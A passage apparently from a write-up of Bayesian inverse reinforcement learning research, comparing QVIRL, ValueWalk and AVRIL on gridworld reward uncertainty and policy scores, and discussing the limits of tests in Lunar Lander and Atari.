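|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ValueWalk's distribution of rewards | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
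| Log density of the true rewards (higher is better) | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Score of the resulting policy | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

The score is 0 for a random policy and 100 for an optimal one. AVRIL greatly understates the uncertainty about the rewards because it keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values. It does so even though the researchers gave it an advantage by tuning it on other grids to minimise its distance from ValueWalk's samples.

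Interval coverage and log density are weaker evidence than the policy scores that QVIRL learns from the demonstrations. The true rewards came from the prior, so a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have 90% of them inside its intervals, with a log density of about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's −2.43. The demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 squares, and most rewards remain almost as uncertain as under the prior. The policy scores are better evidence, but on the predicted policy QVIRL is only a little closer to ValueWalk than AVRIL is.

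When the researchers planned for the worst 10% of cases, QVIRL's policy had an average return of 49.7 in those cases, compared with 62.1 for ValueWalk's. QVIRL therefore seems to approximate the middle of the posterior better than its extremes. Samples from ValueWalk can help choose a better family of distributions. On the 3 × 3 grid, for example, the posterior for a dangerous square had a strongly lopsided shape, which a Gaussian can't reproduce.

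Bajgar and colleagues used small grids for two other tests. In one, the method chose the starting state of each new demonstration it requested. QVIRL improved nearly as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. In the other, they gave QVIRL the wrong value of $\alpha$, the expert's reliability. Slightly underestimating it did less harm than overestimating it.

There is no near-exact posterior to compare with in Lunar Lander or Atari, and good results on grids don't rule out every problem that could arise in those tasks. On the grids, QVIRL had the transition probabilities and could average over all possible next states. In the continuous tasks, it used a single observed next state for each action, an approximation that the comparison with ValueWalk did not test.
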